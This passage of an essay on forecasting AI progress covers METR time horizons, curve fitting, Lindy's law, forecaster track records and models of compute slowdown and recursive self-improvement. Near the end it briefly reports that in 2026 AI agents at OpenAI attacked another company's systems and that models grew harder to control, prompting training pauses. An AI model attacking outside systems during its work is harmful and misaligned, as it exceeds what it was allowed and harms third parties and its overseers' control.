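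Becker gives RE-Bench as an example of tasks with a score that the AI can keep checking, and its tasks produced most of the 40% difference for Opus 4.6. That fits his second reason, but the evidence comes from one model. Epoch's results on other measures make pure luck less likely, although the measures include many of the same models.

Modelling choices can also bend a line if they affect new models more than old ones. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls with the task's length along an S-shaped curve. With $t$ for the length of the task, $h$ for the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve,

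$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure wrongly penalized steep curves. METR says that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

The curve is also sensitive to silly mistakes. Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and some doubled the horizon at an 80% success rate.

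These corrections are large for a single model but smaller for the trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Going from there to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 takes 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time would be 153 days.

### Exponential or S-curve?

All growth in the physical world levels off eventually, so it would be useful to see the bend coming. Unfortunately the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. A common S-curve, the logistic, has the form

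$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the time at which $y$ reaches half the ceiling. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and

$$y \approx L\,e^{r(t - t_0)}.$$

The early data therefore determine the growth rate and one combination of the ceiling $L$ and the midpoint $t_0$, but not $L$ and $t_0$ separately. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by one doubling time gives the same early curve, so a good fit to past data can't locate the ceiling.

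When $y$ is a fraction $y/L$ of the ceiling, the logistic is below the matching exponential by the same fraction, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. Many of METR's horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and the logistic doesn't fall to half the exponential until its midpoint, when only one doubling is left. A longer series of measurements would show the bend sooner, but a forecaster who refits an exponential after every new result will mistake part of the bend for a slightly lower growth rate.

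Comparing how well different curves fit the data doesn't help much in telling whether a trend is stable. Several of Epoch's accelerating curves fitted about equally well, including an exponential and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Epoch was testing for acceleration, and six of its eight curves can't bend downwards.

Evidence about a ceiling has to come from outside the trend curve. A test's ceiling, for example, is its maximum score minus the points for any faulty questions. Engineers knew about the minimum voltage that limited clock speed before the trend stopped. A known ceiling may still apply only to the current method, and a later method may continue the trend past it.

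### A checklist, applied to METR's time horizon

METR's trend is a good one to try the checks on, because METR has published so much about its weaknesses.

1. **How long and noisy is the record?** The interval for the doubling time since 2023 implies that horizons grow between 5-fold and 11-fold in one year, and between 23-fold and 113-fold in two. That covers uncertainty about the choice of tasks, but not future shocks.
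2. **What does the scale mean?** Hours of human work are easier to interpret than percentages. But METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and METR thinks about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Allowing for this might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
3. **Does progress carry over to other tasks?** To some extent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons doubling every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software. These are mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.
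4. **Has the test changed?** Yes, in January 2026, and the fitting method changed in March. Points from different versions shouldn't go on the same line unless METR has recalculated them.
5. **How close is the ceiling?** Very close. On its tracker, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.
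6. **Has the slope changed?** Probably, at least for software and mathematics. The size of the change is uncertain, and so is whether it extends to work that is harder to check.
7. **Could the curve be bending?** The data can't tell us. Horizons have no known maximum, and the latest measurements are the least reliable ones.

On this evidence, software time horizons will probably keep growing quickly over the next year if investment continues, doubling every three to seven months. The trend is much too uncertain to pinpoint the month when AI will complete a month-long task, and results from new models will add little information about it until METR has longer tasks to test them on.

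## What does dependence on effort mean for forecasts of AI progress?

The last forecast, that software time horizons will keep doubling every three to seven months, assumed that investment continues. Every extrapolated trend rests on an assumption like this, though people often leave it out. The trend was steady while AI companies spent more money, hired more staff and kept looking for new methods, so anyone who extends it assumes they will keep doing all three at about the same rate. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster states which inputs they assume will continue.

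*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from METR's team, projects that AI systems will do a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027 if horizons keep doubling every four months, as they had since 2024. If horizons instead double every seven months, the long-run rate, AI systems will get there by the end of 2029. The post advises against extending either trend much further, because AI systems will probably be speeding up AI research by then, while limits on compute might slow progress around 2030.

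A conditional forecast is not yet the probability that something will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance by 2030 if spending keeps growing and 30% if it stalls, and thinks there is a 75% chance that it keeps growing. The overall probability is

$$0.75 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.675.$$

Someone who quotes only the 80% has assumed that spending can't stall.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

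In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that patterns in past data can disappear when governments rely on them, which economists call the Lucas critique. For example, if unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high, a government might try to create jobs by keeping inflation high. But people would come to expect the inflation and plan for it, and the extra jobs would vanish.

A forecast of technical progress can fail in a similar way if people read it and stop working. In the earlier example, a field of 100 people works at a speed that grows with the square root of their number. If half of them read a forecast of success in ten years and stop working because they think they aren't needed, the solution takes 14 years.

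The forecaster could allow for this. Suppose the number of people who stay is five times the forecast in years, so that 50 stay after a ten-year forecast and 100 after a twenty-year one. If $T$ is the forecast, it comes true only when

$$T = \frac{100}{\sqrt{5T}},$$

which gives about 12.6 years, with 63 people still working. Any shorter forecast would prove too optimistic because people believed it.

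Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, as the chip industry's roadmaps did. Joel Becker writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that belief in the trend lines drives the goals of major AI companies. For AI as a whole, a steep trend probably attracts more money and people than it drives away. Discouragement is a bigger worry in small fields, where a few people may decide not to join because they have heard that bigger models will solve the problem.

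### How much weight should extrapolation get?

People who doubt that AI progress will continue often point out that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, or sigmoids. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander agrees, but replies that knowing this doesn't help predict when a trend will end. He thinks the best way to predict that is to understand the process behind the trend. For people who don't understand the process, he proposes Lindy's law as a default, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

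The rule assumes that we are equally likely to be looking at the trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted $t$ years so far and that is a fraction $u$ of its whole life, the whole life is $t/u$. The trend ends within the next $s$ years if $u$ is greater than $t/(t+s)$. Since $u$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the probability of that is

$$1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}.$$

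Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. On that dating, it has a $2/(7+2)$, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 12.5% if it started with AlexNet in 2012, but 50% if it started in 2024, when METR's line seemed to get steeper. The rule also counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, including one where progress speeds up.

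The rule also doesn't use any information about effort. It would still give 22% if every AI company announced that it was halving its budget. Alexander means it only for people who know nothing about the cause of a trend, but we know that this one has depended on growing budgets. He says that anyone who predicts a stop should explain why, which seems fair, but anyone who predicts seven more years of the same growth should also explain who will pay for it. A budget of $10 billion that triples every year passes $2 trillion in five years.

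He gives three examples of forecasters who predicted a plateau too early. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth in solar power would level off, and it didn't. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was above their curve.

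Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Someone who extrapolated processor clock speeds in 2003, or Spain's economic growth in 2009, would have been badly wrong in the other direction.

Some defenders of extrapolation argue that thinking about causes can make forecasts worse, because we can list the limits of the methods we know but not the methods nobody has invented yet, and so we overestimate the obstacles. Critics have asked how well extrapolation has worked, and for which kinds of trends. Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies partly answers that question, but it covered costs, not benchmark scores. The defenders' argument also depends on people continuing to look for new methods, so it is a poor reason to think that progress would continue if they stopped.

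In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but a bad one for tasks it can hardly do at all. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level AI in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that it was still a century or more away. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

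For such tasks, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. He assumes the computation needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's is between what people have already used, perhaps $10^{30}$ FLOP, and $10^{45}$, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. If each power of ten is equally likely and total computation grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run the system.

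That answer depends largely on the assumption about powers of ten, which is about as speculative as Alexander's rule. But Erdil's method at least has an input other than the date. If total computation grew only tenfold by 2030, the same calculation would give about 7% before any adjustment.

### How forecasters have done

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The first answers came in June 2022:

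| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters overestimated progress only on the robustness benchmark. They had little incentive to work hard because the prizes were about $80 per person for each benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the 50.3% reached four years earlier was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

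The size of the error on MATH depended on one team's timing. Google published Minerva on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

The trend on MATH in 2021 implied even less progress than the forecasters expected, so this case should not count as a success for extrapolating trends. The forecasters failed to foresee a new method, and an extrapolation would have missed it too.

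Forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, another platform, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU again.

A larger tournament in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other kinds of events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, the experts assigned a probability of 21.4% to the score AI later reached on MATH, 25% to its score on MMLU and 43.5% to its score on QuALITY, the test of understanding long texts. The superforecasters assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

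Experts may still be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That forecast used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark results don't show how many years off the 2050 forecast is, if it is off at all.

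The errors also go in both directions. Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which people predicted AI progress in 2025. One participant later found that their forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

### If compute grows more slowly

None of these results shows what would happen if companies stopped increasing their effort, because they kept increasing it throughout. For that, a forecaster needs a model, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues in which algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments. With $A$ for the efficiency of the algorithms and $E$ for experimental compute, the rate of improvement is

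$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Suppose training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute. The earlier equation for the horizon's growth then becomes

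$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}.$$

The coefficient on $g_{\text{compute}}$ is constant, so forecasters can estimate it from past data and apply it to any future path of compute. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate.

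With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. If doublings took seven months before 2028 and 14 months from then on, a milestone reached in 2027 would not be delayed, while one that still needed six doublings at the start of 2028 would be three and a half years late.

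The results don't change much when Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. If laboratories keep hiring at the same rate, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The results depend much more on the assumption that $\gamma$ stays constant. They find some evidence that returns to compute fall as models get bigger. When they allow for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

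Becker, who worked on the model, now thinks that AI may reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown in compute makes a difference. Recent data make this plausible. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month of work. At four months per doubling, AI would reach a month around May 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. The delay in the model would then affect only tasks longer than that.

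### If AI systems do the research

Research effort could instead grow much faster because AI systems supply it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* said that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and METR's latest measured horizons are close to that.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a future in which AI does all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. The outcome depends on the return to research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles.

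Each doubling of software requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, from twice as many AI researchers. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}.$$

If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling of 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in under a year, but then progresses much more slowly. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. With $r = 3$, they take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and software would improve infinitely in less than three months if nothing else limited it.

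Forethought relies mostly on an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These estimates measure effort by the number of people in a field, which is crude. Future AI researchers would also need computers for their experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks these obstacles would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

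Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough, with AI doing only part of the research. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. In their model this happens if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1.$$

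Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the proportional rise in research effort when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5. They estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1. The condition then holds only if each point on the index raises research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

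They compare this with the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even a fourfold gain averages only 9% per point, and reaching the threshold over the same period would have taken about a twelvefold gain. But the effect of each point is probably growing, so the average may understate the current effect.

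The comparison also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess for all kinds of training is a tenfold gain a year, not threefold. That would raise $r$ to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the tenfold figure fits the rest of the model badly. With compute growing fourfold a year, the model predicts that the index will rise by about 24 points a year if algorithms improve tenfold and about 16 if they improve threefold. The index has actually risen by about 14 or 15 points a year.

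The two analyses are easier to reconcile than they look. In Forethought's scenario, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the research effort, so $\varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C$ equals 1 and $r$ alone determines the outcome. The estimate of $r$ from Cunningham and colleagues would then put a fully automated field almost on the line between an explosion and a fizzle, so a small error in that estimate could change the forecast from one to the other.

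In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the effect of economic growth, which pays for more research. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

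*Lossy self-improvement*, an article on Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential, because adding AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. In a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

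These people agree that research effort matters, though they disagree about much else. An explosion would come from an enormous increase in effort, and a fizzle would happen if even that increase could not keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

### Can the 2026 pauses serve as a test?

In August 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its training after its AI agents had attacked another company's systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more training and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI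 Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

These pauses are poor tests of whether effort matters, although they resemble the sudden changes in effort that made the wartime production data useful. They were short and covered only part of each company's work, so researchers could still analyse results and plan new runs. Other companies kept working. The pauses also happened because the models had become more capable and harder to control, so their timing depended on progress.

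Even a complete two-week halt in research would be almost impossible to see in the data. If Epoch's index rises 15 points a year, the halt would leave it about 0.6 points lower than otherwise, which is less than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If time horizons double every four months, the halt would leave them about 8% lower, but METR's estimates of them are often uncertain by a factor of two.

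Later data don't yet provide a good test of whether the pauses slowed progress. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That gain of about 16 points a year is roughly on trend, but Astra came out less than a week after the August hold ended, so most of its training probably came before the pauses. METR has published no new time horizons since June. A better test would be a halt of six months or more at several companies, with regular measurements of their unreleased models before and after.

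### A worked conditional forecast

Until there is such a test, a forecaster can at least show how much the answer depends on effort. For example, a system might have a 12-hour horizon after a period in which horizons doubled every 4.5 months, compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year. Effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic improvement, then grew 12-fold a year. At those rates, each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute, so a one-month horizon takes about 34 times as much as the 12-hour system, and a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) about 970 times as much.

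Suppose also that $r$ is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and that algorithms improve by an amount proportional to each year's research effort. There are three cases:

1. **Continued effort.** Research effort triples every year, and effective compute keeps growing 12-fold.
2. **Frozen effort.** Spending and research effort stay at their present level. Better chips still raise the compute a laboratory can buy by a factor of 1.4 a year. As in the earlier example of frozen effort, algorithms keep improving but by a constant amount, so their efficiency after $t$ years is $1 + 1.1t$ times today's, not $3^t$.
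3. **Increased effort.** AI systems help research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, while compute grows fourfold as before.

| Research effort | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Frozen | 5.0 years | 12.5 years |
| Increased | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

Freezing effort makes far more difference here than increasing it, partly because the first milestone is so close that extra research has little time to build up. The model also assumes that chips keep improving while effort is frozen. If they stopped improving too, reaching the one-month horizon would take about 30 years. Chip improvement could slow, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and AI companies with frozen budgets would buy less than the chipmakers had planned for.

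These numbers depend on the assumptions, and the frozen case is the least certain because nobody has observed it. If the true starting horizon were six hours instead of 12, reaching a one-month horizon would take about four and a half months longer with continued effort but nearly two years longer with frozen effort. A forecaster who publishes a table like this should also record each year's spending, staff and compute. If the forecast fails, others can check whether the model was wrong or the inputs changed.
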